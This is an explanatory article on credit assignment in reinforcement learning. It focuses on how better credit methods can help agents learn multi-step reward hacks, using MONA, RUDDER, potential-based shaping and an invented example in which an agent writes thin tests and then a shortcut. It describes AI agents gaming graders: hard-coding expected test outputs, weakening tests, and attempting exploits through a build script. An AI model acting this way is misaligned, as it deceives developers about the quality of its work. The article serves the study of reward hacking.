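# Better credit assignment and multi-step reward hacking in reinforcement learning

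## Delayed reward and setup-then-exploit strategies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. A reward often arrives long after the action that earned it. Credit assignment is the part of training that determines how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward, and so how strongly to reinforce that action. AI pioneer Marvin Minsky described the problem in 1961, and researchers have since built many methods for it, mainly to help agents learn skills whose rewards come late.

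Agents also earn unintended rewards by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and some exploits need preparation many steps ahead. Credit assignment methods that trace a late reward to its early cause may also trace the reward from an exploit to the steps that prepared it. If they do, improving these methods also makes agents better at learning to prepare exploits, and developers have to decide how much of the improvement to use.

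### Episodes, returns and advantages

Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard vocabulary. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, such as a game of chess or a coding agent's whole session on a programming problem. At each step the agent picks an action according to its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model the policy is the network itself, and an action can be a single token (a word or a piece of one) or a whole turn that ends in a call to some tool. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode. Counted from step $t$ to the last step $T$, it is

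$$R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$$

and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

The value of a situation, $V(s)$, is the average return that the policy will collect from there. In practice, a second network, the value function or critic, learns to predict it. $Q(s,a)$ is the same average if the agent takes action $a$ first. The advantage of the action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is how much better it does than the policy's average in that situation. The advantage of an early action therefore depends on what the policy does later. For example, picking up a key increases the expected return only if the agent will later open the door.

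Most current training of language models uses some form of policy gradient, a rule that adjusts the agent's parameters $\theta$ after each batch of episodes. With a value prediction $V_t$ subtracted to reduce noise, the update is

$$\Delta\theta = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\,(R_t - V_t)$$

where $h_t$ is what the agent has observed up to step $t$. The gradient term is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more probable, and the bracket, an estimate of the advantage, sets how far to move and whether to move forwards or backwards. Nothing in the formula records how the agent came by the reward. A point from an honest solution and a point from a fooled grader enter $R_t$ as the same number.

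Whole-episode methods weight every action by the episode's return, so a late reward can affect the first action in a single update, though it is combined with all the episode's other rewards. Temporal-difference learning instead learns a value estimate for each step and moves it towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next step. Over many updates, a late reward raises the estimates for earlier and earlier steps.

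### Why a late reward is hard to credit

The longer the gap between an action and its result, the more paths could have led to that result. Many methods rely on recency, treating an action as influential if it came shortly before the reward. Pignatelli and colleagues show how this fails using the key-to-door task, a standard test in which the agent must pick up a key and later use it to open a door with a reward behind it. Early in training, an agent may pick up the key by chance, make hundreds of pointless moves, and then reach the reward. A method that relies on recency gives the pointless moves more credit than picking up the key.

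Discounting builds the same preference into the objective by multiplying each reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its original value. Designers accept this because it makes the gradient estimate less noisy, but it limits the time span over which the agent can learn to act.

Unrelated rewards that arrive between an action and its payoff make credit assignment harder, apart from the effect of the delay itself. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) isolates this effect using tasks with three phases. In the first, the agent can do something useful but earns no reward; in the second, it earns rewards on an unrelated job; in the third, it can collect a further reward if it acted well in the first. The paper derives an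 approximate signal-to-noise ratio for the update to the agent's first-phase behavior. When the variance of the second-phase rewards is large, this ratio is inversely proportional to that variance. It does not depend on the mean of those rewards.

Their experiments match the derivation. In one task the agent had to find a coloured square in a two-room maze, spend 30 seconds collecting apples, and then pick the matching square from a line-up. Agents with a discount factor close enough to 1 solved the task when apples were worth nothing. When apples were worth one point each and the number collected was random, agents with a factor of 0.998 eventually began to learn, but more slowly. Performance collapsed when the researchers raised the variance of the apple reward while holding its average fixed. Larger batches of episodes help, but the amount of data needed rises with the variance.

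Success may also be too rare to learn from. Pignatelli and colleagues distinguish exploration, which has to produce a successful episode, from credit assignment, which has to turn a few such episodes into a dependable habit. Common algorithms often fail at credit assignment, and replaying the rare successes more often improves them considerably. The survey proposes comparing methods by the minimum success rate they need in order to learn, with a lower rate being better, but nobody yet knows what that rate is for a given method. A method that can learn from rarer successes can also learn rarer exploits, so an exploit that an agent finds once in ten thousand episodes may have no lasting effect under a weak method but become a habit under a strong one.

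Language-model agents routinely face long delays before reward. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment methods for language models, gives 10 to more than 100 turns as the typical length of an agent episode, with one reward at the end. In one reported setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same prompt, then gives every token in the attempt the same advantage. A wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as dozens of correct calls after it. Zhang estimates that the signal per action is roughly 100 times worse over 100 turns than over one. This estimate comes from a scaling argument and real tasks will depart from it, but it explains why so much recent work tries to assign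 credit more finely.

### Reward hacking in one step and in several

An agent hacks its reward when it scores highly through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of tool-use tests for language-model agents, uses the term only for exploits aimed at the reward or the measuring mechanism. It treats these as a kind of specification gaming, in which an agent meets an objective as literally stated but misses its purpose. Reward hacking differs from overfitting in that an overfitted agent fails on new cases, whereas a reward hack can carry over to them.

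*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on a training method that limits how far ahead rewards can shape an action, distinguishes single-step from multi-step reward hacking. This is the most important distinction for credit assignment. In single-step reward hacking, the policy takes one undesired action and receives a high reward for it, as when a chatbot flatters the user or a coding agent reads the expected test outputs and hard-codes them. In multi-step reward hacking, the policy earns a high return through an undesired strategy spread over several steps, where at least two of the steps are necessary and no single step is enough.

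Where one step ends is partly a matter of convention. Farquhar and colleagues end a step at a reward, or at any response from the environment that the policy could react to. An agent that writes weak tests and a bad solution in a single output therefore commits a single-step hack, which would become a two-step hack if the environment responded between the two. The choice matters because their method removes only the incentive for multi-step hacks. They advise designers to make each step as large as possible while still being able to evaluate it accurately.

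Farquhar and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that multi-step hacks are harder to catch than single-step ones. There are far more sequences of actions than single actions, early steps can spoil the evidence an overseer uses to judge later ones, and long optimization can carry an agent into situations that no human understands. As an illustration, they cite Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. The rules of Go settle who won, but where the reward may be wrong, a baffling move could be either brilliant or an exploit, and people can't reliably tell which. Farquhar and colleagues concede that a very long or very consequential single step is also very hard to evaluate, so the difference is one of degree.

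A setup-then-exploit strategy is a multi-step reward hack in which an early action earns little reward itself but makes a later exploit possible. It resembles the key-to-door task, with something like a weakened test in place of the key. An agent can also learn the setup by accident, if training happens to reward it for some other reason. The agent then has to look only a few steps ahead to find the exploit. Farquhar and colleagues expect this accidental route to be much less dangerous than explicit optimization for the whole plan, because long exploits that look good are hard to find by luck, but they do not test this.

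Direct observations of long exploits are still few. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, found several attempted exploits that took 30 to 40 steps or more, including one through the build script in a task to rewrite Kubernetes in Rust. The attempts used between 5% and 45% of the tokens of an honest run on the same task. At least one attempt occurred on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, but no run delivered an exploit that earned reward. If these had been training episodes, there would have been no reward from an exploit to assign to earlier steps. The step counts also measure only the length of the exploits, not whether all the steps were needed. Other work mostly notes the lack of evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* observes that many evaluations use short tasks while deployed agents work over many steps, and *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement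 Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves exploits built from a sequence of intermediate actions to future research.

### An invented example: thin tests

In a small made-up example, a coding agent acts for 20 steps. At step 3 it writes tests for its own work, either thorough or thin. At step 20 it submits either a full solution or a shortcut that handles only the easiest inputs. Training rewards the measured score, but the designers want a high true score, such as good results on tests that the agent never sees. Steps 4 to 19 each add an unrelated random reward with mean 0 and variance 1. At the start of training the agent writes thin tests 10% of the time and, independently, takes the shortcut 10% of the time.

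| Tests (step 3) | Submission (step 20) | Measured score | True score | Share of episodes at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Full | 6 | 6 | 81% |
| Thorough | Shortcut | 0 | 0 | 9% |
| Thin | Full | 6 | 6 | 9% |
| Thin | Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 1% |

The case resembles a task that Farquhar and colleagues built, in which a model writes tests and then code, and a grader checks whether the tests are correct but not how much they cover. Here, a shortcut that passes the tests scores higher than a full solution, as could happen under any scoring rule that penalizes long code.

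Thin tests gain the agent nothing without the shortcut, because a full solution scores 6 whichever tests it wrote. Taking the shortcut without thin tests lowers the score from 6 to 0. Only the combination scores 10, so it meets the definition of a multi-step reward hack. An agent that always combines the two has the best possible policy by the measured score, but its true score is 0, the lowest possible and the same as for a shortcut that thorough tests would have caught. None of this is visible at the start, when the average measured score is 5.5, the average true score is 5.4, and the two scores differ in only one episode in a hundred.

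Let $q$ be the probability that the agent takes the shortcut. Thin tests then lead to an average score of $6 + 4q$ and thorough tests to $6 - 6q$, a gap of $10q$. With $q = 0.1$, the averages are 6.4 and 5.4. The policy's overall average is 5.5, so thin tests have an advantage of +0.9 and thorough tests −0.1. A perfectly accurate credit method would therefore reinforce thin tests from the first update. Of the 1.0 gap, 0.6 arises because thin tests miss shortcuts that would otherwise score 0, and the other 0.4 is the bonus for the exploit.

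What happens next depends on whether the agent considers its earlier tests when it submits. The reward for the submission is immediate, so an agent that considers them can quickly learn to use the shortcut after thin tests and avoid it after thorough ones. Thin tests then earn 10 points and thorough ones 6, so the advantage of thin tests grows to 4 points as the exploit becomes habitual. An agent that ignores its earlier tests averages 1 point from the shortcut and 6 from a full solution, so training drives $q$ towards zero and the advantage of thin tests shrinks with it.

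Noise slows the learning of the early step. The sixteen unrelated rewards have a combined variance of 16, or a standard deviation of 4, while the gap in average return between thin and thorough tests is 1. Averaging returns under the starting policy takes roughly 780 episodes to separate the two by two standard errors, compared with about 70 without the unrelated rewards. A credit method that filtered out those rewards would therefore identify thin tests as the higher-reward choice with less than a tenth of the data.

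### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical derivations show what a credit assignment method can change in principle, such as whether it changes which policy is best or only how fast training reaches that policy. They depend on assumptions like exact value estimates, and they cannot show how often a real agent will find an exploit by chance.

Some delayed-reward tasks, such as key-to-door, test whether a method can find an early cause of a later reward under controlled delay and noise. The measured and true scores are the same in these tasks, so a good result demonstrates that ability but doesn't show whether it leads to reward hacking. Training reports for language-model agents cover larger-scale, more realistic work, but a higher benchmark score can come from either skill or exploitation, and only a separate check, such as held-out tests, can distinguish the two.

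In experiments with a deliberately flawed reward, researchers record both the measured score and the true one, so they can see when the first rises while the second falls. These experiments are less realistic, though, because the designers plant the exploit, keep the episodes short, and sometimes handicap the model. In their test-writing task, Farquhar and colleagues told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, so that training had something to improve. They believe this instruction affected what the model explored.

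## What theory says a credit method can change

A credit method can change how fast an agent learns a behaviour, and it can change which policy has the highest expected return under the training objective. In the thin-tests example, the best policy by the measured score is to write thin tests and submit the shortcut, which earns 10 points against 6 for honest work. If a method changes only the learning speed, the exploit remains the best policy, but the agent may learn it faster or more slowly, or not at all if training stops early. A method that changes the ranking of policies can remove the incentive to prepare the exploit, or create an incentive that the designers never intended.

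### Moving reward without changing the total

Many credit methods take reward that arrives at the end of an episode and move it to earlier steps. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that this leaves the best policy unchanged as long as every policy keeps the same expected return. The paper calls two decision problems return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and meet this condition.

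A policy's expected return is the sum, over all possible episodes, of each episode's probability times its return. An episode's probability depends on the policy and on how the environment responds, and moving reward around within the episode changes neither. So if every episode keeps its return, every policy keeps its expected return, and the best policy does not change.

In the thin-tests example, the table starts from the initial policy's average score of 5.5 and credits each step with the change in expected score it caused, leaving out the unrelated rewards at steps 4 to 19.

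| Episode | Paid at the start | Paid at step 3 | Paid at step 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests, full solution | 5.5 | −0.1 | +0.6 | 6 |
| Thorough tests, shortcut | 5.5 | −0.1 | −5.4 | 0 |
| Thin tests, full solution | 5.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 | 6 |
| Thin tests, shortcut | 5.5 | +0.9 | +3.6 | 10 |

The totals equal the original measured scores. The agent now receives the 0.9 for thin tests when it writes them, and the exploit episode still has the highest total reward. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this kind of split optimal because the expected future reward is zero after every step, so the average immediate reward is enough to judge an action. They also prove that every action keeps the same advantage as in the original problem. The split is optimal only for the policy that produced it, so the method has to recalculate the rewards once the agent takes the shortcut more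 often.

In practice a neural network predicts the return, with some error. To keep the total exact, Arjona-Medina and colleagues add a final reward equal to the actual return minus the sum of the rewards assigned to the steps. Without this correction, the predictor's errors become part of the objective. An algorithm that trains each action only on the reward assigned to its own step also needs the return to be divided among the steps in a close to optimal way, because it ignores later rewards.

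### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping is an older way to give early credit. The designer adds bonus rewards for progress, but the agent may learn to collect the bonus instead of finishing the task. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, and it rode in a loop, earning the bonus repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every situation, and pays the following for each move from situation $s$ to situation $s'$:

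$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The discounted bonuses in an episode sum to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$ because the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, this sum depends only on the starting state, which no action can influence. Without discounting, a cyclist who rides in a circle loses on one half of the loop the bonus he gained on the other. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that this kind of shaping is a special case of their result, since subtracting a constant from the potential makes the bonuses in each episode sum to zero.

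A designer who worries about thin tests might give 5 points at step 3 for thorough ones. If the points are a flat bonus, honest work rises from 6 to 11 and becomes the best policy, ahead of the exploit at 10. If they come from a potential, with $\Phi = 5$ while thorough tests exist and zero once the episode ends, the agent receives 5 points at step 3 and loses them when it submits, so the totals are 6 and 10 again. Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, which makes it safe to use with a correct score but means it can't remove a reward hack from the best policy.

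Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added bonus may lead to a worse policy unless the designer can assume more about the environment. This applies to bonuses that must be safe in every environment. The designer has more freedom in a single task, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to all reward changes that preserve the best policies there. The potential may also vary over time, a generalization that the course notes *Reward Shaping* attribute to Devlin and Kudenko (2012). This is useful when the potential is a learned value function, which changes throughout training.

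### Discounts, short horizons and biased step scores

Hung and colleagues describe discounting as a deliberate bias, because the average update no longer follows the gradient of the full return. In the thin-tests example, a discount alone changes nothing, because all four outcomes give their reward at step 20 and those rewards shrink by the same factor. The discount matters once the setup has an immediate penalty.

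Suppose a style checker deducts 1 point for thin tests at step 3. Without a discount, the exploit still earns more than honest work, 9 points to 6. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the exploit is worth $10\gamma^{17} - 1$ at step 3 and honest work is worth $6\gamma^{17}$, so the exploit is better only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.92. At 0.99 the exploit is still the better policy, but at 0.9 honest work is best. An honest skill that loses 1 point during preparation and gains 4 points seventeen steps later has the same threshold, so a discount that deters this exploit also deters the skill.

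A truncated horizon ignores all rewards beyond a certain number of steps. If training credits each action with only the next ten rewards, the score at step 20 has no effect on the credit for writing tests at step 3. Thin and thorough tests then earn equal credit, and even a small penalty on thin tests makes thorough tests the better choice. Farquhar and colleagues base their training method on this effect. Truncation doesn't change the incentive at step 20, however, so an agent that writes thin tests by accident will still learn to exploit them.

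Hung and colleagues observed a counterpart of this that did not involve reward hacking. In the coloured-square task, agents with a discount factor of 0.96 did not learn to search for the square, but they did use it when they came across it by accident. This brought their score to about 4.5, slightly better than chance.

An agent trained with a short horizon can still act with foresight if its step rewards already contain a forecast of later rewards. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that a well-chosen potential allows a much lower discount factor, and describes earlier work that trained controllers directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero. The main test in that work was balancing a pole on a cart, using a value function from simulation as the potential. When the value function was too inaccurate, the researchers had to raise the discount factor.

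The same thing can happen with an exploit. If the potential is the highest measured score still within reach, it is 10 before step 3, 10 after thin tests and 6 after thorough ones. Without a discount, the bonus at step 3 is 0 for thin tests and −4 for thorough ones. An agent trained only on immediate reward would choose thin tests, because the bonus already reflects the later payoff. Developers who use a short horizon to prevent planned exploits therefore need to check whether any step reward is a prediction of the later measured score.

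A step score that adds points without later subtracting them can shift the best policy toward or away from reward hacking. The flat bonus of 5 for thorough tests made honest work the best policy. A scorer that gives short tests 1 extra point would accidentally teach the agent to write thin tests, the setup for the shortcut, even if the agent had never tried the shortcut.

Value transport, the method Hung and colleagues propose, also adds a fictitious reward at an earlier step, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Hung and colleagues accept that needless transport can bias behaviour. On ordinary tasks that do not need long-term credit, their agent generally matched the same agent without transport and did slightly worse on one task. However, those tasks had no exploit that the extra reward could reinforce.

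### How many episodes the setup takes to learn

If a method preserves returns, what it can change is the speed of learning. The speed depends on how many episodes it takes to tell two early actions apart. Let $d$ be the difference in mean return between them, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ the variances of the returns that follow each. After $n$ episodes of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{(v_1+v_2)/n}$. Requiring $d$ to be at least two standard errors gives

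$$n = \frac{4(v_1+v_2)}{d^2}$$

In the thin-tests example, $d$ is $10q$, where $q$ is the probability of the shortcut. The scores contribute a variance of $16q(1-q)$ after thin tests and $36q(1-q)$ after thorough ones, and the unrelated rewards add 16 to each.

| Shortcut rate | Difference $d$ | Episodes of each kind, with unrelated rewards | Episodes of each kind, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
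| 10% | 1.0 | 147 | 19 |
| 1% | 0.1 | about 13,000 | 206 |
| 0% | 0 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

These figures are lower than the 780 episodes given earlier because they assume equal numbers of thin and thorough tests, whereas the starting policy writes thin tests only one time in ten. The figure of 206 is rough because that many thin-test episodes contain about two exploits, too few for a reliable average.

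Removing the unrelated rewards makes the agent learn the setup about 8 times faster when it takes the shortcut 10% of the time, and about 63 times faster at 1%. Putting the variances into the formula shows why the gain grows:

$$n = \frac{2.08\,(1-q)}{q} + \frac{1.28}{q^2}$$

The first term comes from variation in the scores and the second from the unrelated rewards. The second term grows much faster as the exploit becomes rarer. At a rate of 0.1%, the agent needs about 2,100 episodes of each kind without noise from the unrelated rewards and about 1.3 million with it. Without that noise, roughly two sampled exploits are enough no matter how rare the exploit is, so better credit helps most with exploits that the agent tries, but only rarely.

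A better credit method does nothing for an exploit that the agent never tries. With no shortcuts in the data, every episode scores 6 whichever tests the agent wrote, so no credit method can tell the tests apart. Exploration has to produce the combination of tests and shortcut first. In Hung and colleagues' account of the key-to-door task, the agent likewise had to pick up the key at random, in a small fraction of early episodes, before the method had something to credit.

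The calculation uses only measured scores, so it applies equally to an honest skill. For example, an agent can write a script at step 3 that reproduces a reported bug, or skip it. At step 20 it submits either a routine patch, which scores 6, or a deeper repair, which scores 10 if the script guided it and 0 otherwise. Here the measured score is also the true score. The payoffs are the same as before, so every number in the table is too.

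A credit method can still affect exploits and honest skills differently if the agent tries them at different rates. With a budget of 5,000 episodes of each kind, the noisy method can learn behaviours that the agent tries more than about 1.6% of the time, and the noise-free method can learn those above about 0.04%. Both methods could learn a skill tried 5% of the time, but only the noise-free method could learn an exploit, or an equally rare honest skill, tried 0.1% of the time. Weaker credit assignment keeps the agent from learning rare behaviours, so it protects against exploits only to the extent that they are rarer than the skills the developers want.

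### The same result for policy gradients

The supplement to Hung and colleagues' paper carries out a similar analysis for the policy gradient in their three-phase tasks. They define the signal as the squared length of the average update to the agent's first-phase behaviour. The noise is the variance of that update, summed over all parameters. For an undiscounted return, they derive

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{\lVert \mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] \rVert^2}{\text{Var}(\text{phase 2 reward}) \cdot C(\theta) + \text{Var}(\Delta\theta \mid \text{no phase 2})}$$

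where $C(\theta)$ depends on the policy and not on the rewards. The unrelated rewards of the second phase drop out of the numerator because first-phase actions do not influence them, and only their variance remains, in the denominator. The derivation treats the two phases as independent and ignores the traces that the second phase leaves in the agent's memory.

The sample-size formula has the same form, with the squared difference $d^2$ as the signal and $v_1 + v_2$ as the noise. Part of the noise comes from unrelated rewards and part from the task itself. Averaging over $S$ independent episodes multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by $S$, so the number of episodes needed is inversely proportional to the ratio for a single episode.

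In the standard second phase of Hung and colleagues' tasks, each apple is worth 5 points and the number of apples is random, so the reward of an agent that collects them all has a variance of 630. Opening the door in the third phase is worth 10 points. If an agent with the key opens the door one time in ten, the key is worth 1 point on average, and the sample-size formula requires about 5,000 episodes with the key and 5,000 without it.

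Delay can also slow learning even without unrelated rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved that temporal-difference learning, which passes value back one step at a time, needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the length of the delay. Methods that assign credit directly to the early step avoid this slowdown, for both setups and skills.

### What the derivations leave out

The theorems on preserved returns compare policies by their exact expected returns, but Pignatelli and colleagues define credit assignment as learning an action's influence on an outcome from a finite amount of experience. The difference matters because the guarantees for learning algorithms often hold only under very demanding conditions. Q-learning, for example, which estimates the value of every action in every situation, is certain to converge on the best policy only if the agent tries every action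 in every situation infinitely often, which is impossible in a real training run. Two methods that both preserve returns can therefore produce different behaviour in a run of fixed length, because one may learn fast enough to pick up a rare reward hack that the other never learns.

The proofs also assume a finite list of situations, each with its own value, whereas large agents use neural networks, in which an update for one situation changes behaviour in others. Arjona-Medina and colleagues say that convergence to the best policy is hard to prove for their method, because training may settle at a stable point that is not the best, and they warn that redistribution may introduce spurious reward signals. Because updates affect other situations, the last row of the sample-size table is less reassuring about reward hacking. A network that has learned to write thin tests on one task may also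 write them on another where it has never tried the shortcut, so the setup would already be in place.

An agent's early behavior affects what it explores later. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) proved that a learner given potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as a learner without bonuses that starts with the potential added to its value estimates. For a broad class of policies, the two learners also behave identically. The potential therefore serves as an initial guess about which situations are good, and this guess guides the agent until experience corrects it. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the best policy stays the same.

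That reassurance is weaker when training can settle on more than one policy. Suppose an agent writes thin tests with probability $p$ and ignores its earlier tests when it submits. The shortcut then earns $10p$ on average and a full solution earns 6, so the shortcut earns more only if $p$ is above 0.6. If $p$ starts at 0.1, the agent gives up the shortcut, although the exploit remains the best policy. If an early bias towards thin tests pushes $p$ above 0.6, the agent moves towards the exploit instead. For a learner that relies on value estimates, a potential that favours thin tests could supply that bias without changing any policy's return.

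## Return decomposition

Moving a late reward to earlier steps does not change the best policy as long as each episode keeps its total, but a method must still choose which steps receive the reward. In return decomposition, a model learns to predict an episode's return, and the training method divides that prediction among the steps. Arjona-Medina and colleagues built the original version, RUDDER (return decomposition for delayed rewards). Later methods train the model differently or divide the total differently.

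### How RUDDER assigns step rewards

RUDDER turns credit assignment into an ordinary prediction task. The training data are finished episodes, each labelled with its return. The predictor is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward in an internal memory. After every step it outputs a prediction of the whole episode's return. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, the reward for that step is

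$$\hat{r}_t = g_t - g_{t-1}$$

A step that raises the prediction by 2 earns 2 points, and a step that leaves it unchanged earns nothing. As before, a final correction keeps the total exact. When the predictions are accurate, the expected future reward is zero after every step, because any predictable change would already be part of the prediction. The learner can then evaluate each action by its average immediate reward.

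This is faster than averaging whole returns because a finished episode shows where much of the variation came from. Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the example of a watch repairer deciding whether repairing a certain brand is profitable. Delivery costs come later and depend partly on the brand, through packing, and partly on things like the weather. A repairer who averages total costs needs many deliveries before the effect of the weather evens out. A model trained on completed deliveries can learn how much the weather adds and subtract it, so the brand's own cost becomes clear much sooner. In the thin-tests example, the unrelated rewards at steps 4 to 19 correspond to the weather. If the network observes them, each one changes the prediction at its own step, and none of their variance enters the reward for step 3.

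Contribution analysis divides a prediction among its inputs, and taking differences between consecutive predictions is only one way to do it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also consider two general methods for neural networks, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. Both use information from later in the sequence, so the reward for a step can depend on what happened afterwards and tends to have high variance. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore prefer differences. They also argue that errors in consecutive predictions largely cancel, since both predictions contain the same estimate of the rest of the episode.

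A predictor can be accurate and still give no credit to the right step. In a key-to-door task, the agent's situation usually includes a flag that shows whether it holds the key. A network can read this flag at the last step and predict the reward perfectly without detecting when the agent picked up the key. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this problem explaining away. They address it by feeding the network the change between consecutive situations. The flag then appears only at the step where the agent takes the key, so the network has to store it. A coding agent's tests likewise stay in the repository until submission, so a predictor that reads the final files could miss step 3. A predictor that reads changes to the files could not rely on that shortcut.

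RUDDER also stores episodes with unexpected rewards in a buffer and trains the network more often on those with large prediction errors. In the version for Atari games, the buffer holds 128 samples, ranked by prediction error and by how far their return is from the buffer's average. A first successful exploit would rank high on both measures, so the buffer would preserve it as readily as it would a rare skill.

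### The thin-tests example without the noise

Suppose the predictor is accurate and has separated out the unrelated rewards. The agent writes thin tests in 10% of episodes, and when it writes thorough tests, it takes the shortcut 10% of the time. The table shows how the values for an exploit episode change as the agent takes the shortcut more often after thin tests.

| Shortcut rate after thin tests | Prediction before step 3 | Reward for thin tests | Reward for the shortcut | Total |
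|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 | +0.9 | +3.6 | 10 |
| 50% | 5.66 | +2.34 | +2.0 | 10 |
| 90% | 5.82 | +3.78 | +0.4 | 10 |

At the start, the shortcut receives most of the credit because the network does not expect it. Once the agent follows thin tests with the shortcut 90% of the time, the network already predicts a score of 9.6 when it sees thin tests, so the shortcut adds only 0.4. Most of the credit now goes to writing the thin tests, which looks harmless because the agent has not yet submitted anything wrong. An agent that writes thin tests and then submits a full solution now receives −3.6 in credit at step 20, because it scores 6 when the network predicted 9.6.

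The credit moves again if thin tests also become a habit. When the agent writes them in 90% of episodes, the prediction before step 3 rises to 9.18, so thin tests earn only +0.42 and thorough tests lose 3.78. The gap is still 4.2 points, so the incentive for thin tests is as strong as before, but it now appears mainly as a penalty for the honest alternative.

The bug-reproducing script is the honest skill with matching payoffs, so its figures would be identical under the same assumptions. In that case, the developers want early credit.

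### RUDDER on delayed rewards

Arjona-Medina and colleagues designed three small tasks to expose the weaknesses of competing methods. The Choice is the closest to the thin-tests example. Only the agent's first action matters, and one of the two options earns a fixed bonus. After that the agent moves at random between "charged" and "neutral" states, and each visit to a charged state changes the final score. These changes average zero, but they hide the bonus, and their variance grows with episode length. The agent receives a single reward at the end.

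The researchers compared RUDDER with Monte Carlo learning, which averages the returns of whole episodes, and with a form of Q-learning. They counted the episodes each method needed before the agent chose the better first action almost every time, apart from deliberate exploration. The table gives means over 100 runs. (The paper's caption refers to a grid world, but the results belong to The Choice.)

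| Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER took about 3,100 to 4,200 episodes to learn at delays of up to 50 steps, while Monte Carlo needed about 73,000 at a delay of 50. RUDDER's individual runs varied widely, with a mean of 4,112 episodes and a standard deviation of 3,769 at a delay of 25. These figures don't show that the speed-up over Monte Carlo is exponential in the delay, as the paper suggests. Monte Carlo's learning time rose about 6.7-fold while the delay rose fivefold, which is close to what growing variance alone would produce. RUDDER's roughly constant learning time is the stronger result, because it shows that the network learned to account for the random visits.

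In a second task, a grid world, the agent has to walk to a bomb and defuse it, although each step towards the bomb brings a small penalty and each step away brings a small reward. RUDDER learned the task faster than Monte Carlo, Q-learning and a tree-search method at every delay tested.

The third task, Trace-Back, tests potential-based shaping. If the agent moves up and then right at the start, it loses 50 points immediately and gains 150 at the end. Any other opening earns 50 points immediately and nothing later. With a delay of 20 steps, RUDDER needed roughly 1,050 to 1,160 episodes, the best shaping method about 36,000 and Q-learning about 187,000. The shaping methods used potentials taken from RUDDER's redistribution, but they kept the original reward at the end, so the learner still had to carry it back step by step. The comparison omits Monte Carlo learning because it does not pass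 reward information back through the steps, although the paper notes that it can solve this task very quickly. The results are therefore of little relevance to language-model training that already weights every action by the episode's return. The Choice is the more relevant test because the main difficulty in such training is noise.

The RUDDER paper compared proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm, with and without RUDDER on 52 Atari games, training each version with three random seeds. RUDDER had the higher final score on 29 games and plain PPO on 23, so the two were fairly close overall. The clear gains came on four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. The final score rose from 56 to 192 on Bowling, from 1,616 to 4,770 on Seaquest, from 616 to 1,827 on Solaris and from 820 to 1,350 on Venture. In Bowling, the redistributed reward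 went to the actions that steered the ball, long before the game awarded any points.

For the Atari agent, the researchers saved computation by training the network on stretches of 512 steps and using PPO's value function to estimate the reward that would follow each stretch. A setup more than 512 steps before its payoff would depend on the ordinary value estimate for its credit.

### Learning the division from demonstrations

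An LSTM needs many examples, but successful episodes are scarce in hard tasks. *Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) replaces the LSTM with sequence alignment, which biologists use to find the parts that related proteins share. The method first converts a few successful demonstrations into sequences of events, such as changes in a player's inventory. It then aligns these sequences to find the events they share, giving rare events more weight. As the agent acts, the method scores how well the episode so far matches this shared pattern, and the reward for each step is the change in the score. A final correction again keeps the total reward equal to the true return.

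In a simple task where the agent collects a key and opens a chest, the researchers trained both models on 2, 5 or 10 episodes and checked whether the important actions received above-average reward. On average, alignment detected 96% of these actions and the LSTM detected 46%.

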